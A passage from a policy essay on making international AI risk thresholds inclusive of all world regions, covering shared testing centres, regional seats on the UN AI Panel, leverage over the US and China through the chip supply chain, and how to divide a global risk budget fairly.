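The body that monitors the nuclear test ban is a useful model. It collects data from about 300 stations around the world, shares the data with its member states and trains their analysts. This lets a small country examine a suspected explosion without having to trust American or Russian intelligence.

Countries could similarly pool money, computing power and staff in a shared AI testing centre, and each would receive the results. The UN Panel suggests regional AI safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators and joint PhD programmes between universities. It says developing AI may now take coalitions of countries, and testing could draw on the same coalitions.

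Governments have begun to include more world regions on a small scale. In 2025, members of the network of government AI safety institutes tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. But when the network launched in 2024, Kenya was its only African member and it had no Latin American members.

The two obstacles to including all regions are money and access to models. The UN's High-level Advisory Body had proposed a global AI fund alongside the Panel and the Dialogue, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, but in July 2026 the Panel still described the fund as a proposal. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, but some tests of closed models need access that only the developer can give. A regional centre without an access agreement could not run these tests before a closed model's release, when a threshold matters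 most.

### Do quotas cost expertise?

A panel that reserves seats by region may have to pass over a better-qualified person from a region that has filled its share. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that scientific bodies lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific credibility are out of balance.

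The UN Panel had about 65 applicants for each seat, so a modest regional quota is unlikely to leave it short of able scientists. A shortage is more likely for narrow tasks. Few people can judge how much a frontier model helps someone grow a pathogen, and many of them work in a handful of countries. A panel could apply quotas to its members and let its working groups consult outside specialists from any country.

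Regional knowledge is also a kind of expertise. An estimate of how many people an attack would kill depends on how quickly clinics would notice the attack, and an epidemiologist in Kampala may know more about that than a machine learning professor.

### Do seats bring influence?

People who only comment on a text have less influence than those who write it. Countries from every UN region have nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but of the 2026 edition's 33 writers, apparently only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI, lists an employer outside North America and Western Europe. Two others list no employer.

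The UN Panel's members write their own report, and its content suggests that wider membership made some difference. The report devotes a box to languages that AI serves badly and discusses how poorer countries can test and adapt models. Some of the contrast with the 2026 Safety Report comes from the two mandates, because Bengio and colleagues had narrowed that report to risks from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the UN Panel. A better test of membership's effect would require publishing who led each working group, who wrote the first drafts and what happened to members' comments. If members from Africa mostly reviewed chapters that others had written, more African seats would not solve the problem.

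### What if the United States and China stay out?

Even with regional balance, a threshold needs the consent of the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. If the other 191 countries adopted a strict threshold for training and these two ignored it, development would continue much as before. The United States could realistically stay out, since it voted against the UN Panel's appointment and no longer has an adviser on the Safety Report.

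Other countries still have some leverage. The UN Panel reports that single firms hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI. They include ASML in Europe, which makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the chips. The governments that control these firms could attach conditions to exports. Governments can also block sales of models that exceed their threshold, although this would not stop someone abroad from using such a model against them.

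Most countries have neither a chip industry nor a market that a large developer would be reluctant to lose. They would need to act together to influence these developers, and they also depend on them for AI services. The Panel notes that a supplier can coerce a country by threatening to withdraw computing power. Including these countries now is still useful because the United States and China may later want an agreement. Other governments would then find it easier to support a threshold that every region had helped to write than a private deal between the two.

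### Different harms and different tolerance

The same model can do different amounts of harm in different places. The UN Panel warns that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Institutions also matter. The Panel cites evidence that young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment or wages.

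The benefits are also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Someone in a village without AI would gain little from a new model but could still die in a pandemic that the model helped to cause. People in such places therefore have a reason to want a stricter limit.

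People in places with few doctors could also have more to gain from AI and so accept more risk. According to the UN Panel, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. But such a tool probably doesn't need a frontier model, so a strict threshold for frontier models would not necessarily prevent its use.

Governments' priorities do not necessarily show how much risk they will tolerate. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) stresses sustainable development and digital divides, and governments at the UN Dialogue put capacity-building first. A government can want more access to AI without accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, but he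 also described capability thresholds as a practical approach.

Public attitudes do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question was about AI in general, and nobody seems to have asked people in every region what yearly chance of a catastrophe they would accept. The OECD's survey of experts can't substitute for such a survey, since two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in four rich countries.

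Economists sometimes infer people's tolerance for risk from their income. Suppose an AI model brings a country benefits worth $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people there. If regulators value preventing one death at $10 million, the loss would be $1 trillion, and they would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to one in 1,000. In a poorer country, regulators who used $500,000 per death would accept up to one in 50. An international threshold should value every life equally so that it doesn't allow the most risk in the poorest countries.

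### One threshold or several?

Countries can reasonably set their own limits for harms that stay within their borders. One country might require strong safeguards against mobile-money fraud, and another might worry more about AI in hiring. A common testing standard would still save them work.

Pandemics, self-spreading cyberattacks and loss of control need a common limit, because the risk one region accepts also falls on the others. Separate regional limits would add up, just as separate limits for each model would, so the regions would have to agree on a total amount of risk and then divide it. Dividing it in proportion to current computing power would give the United States and China nearly all of it, while dividing it by population would give most of it to Asia and the Pacific.

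A global average can also hide a danger to one region. Suppose a threshold allowed AI to add one in a million to the average person's yearly risk of death. If a region with a tenth of the world's people bore all of that risk, its residents would each face ten in a million, and the world would still meet the threshold. Governments could prevent this by adding a second limit for the most exposed region, much as US nuclear regulators consider people living close to a plant separately from the wider population. Assessors would then need estimates for each region, and many regions have little evidence to base them on. The UN Panel found that research on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings.
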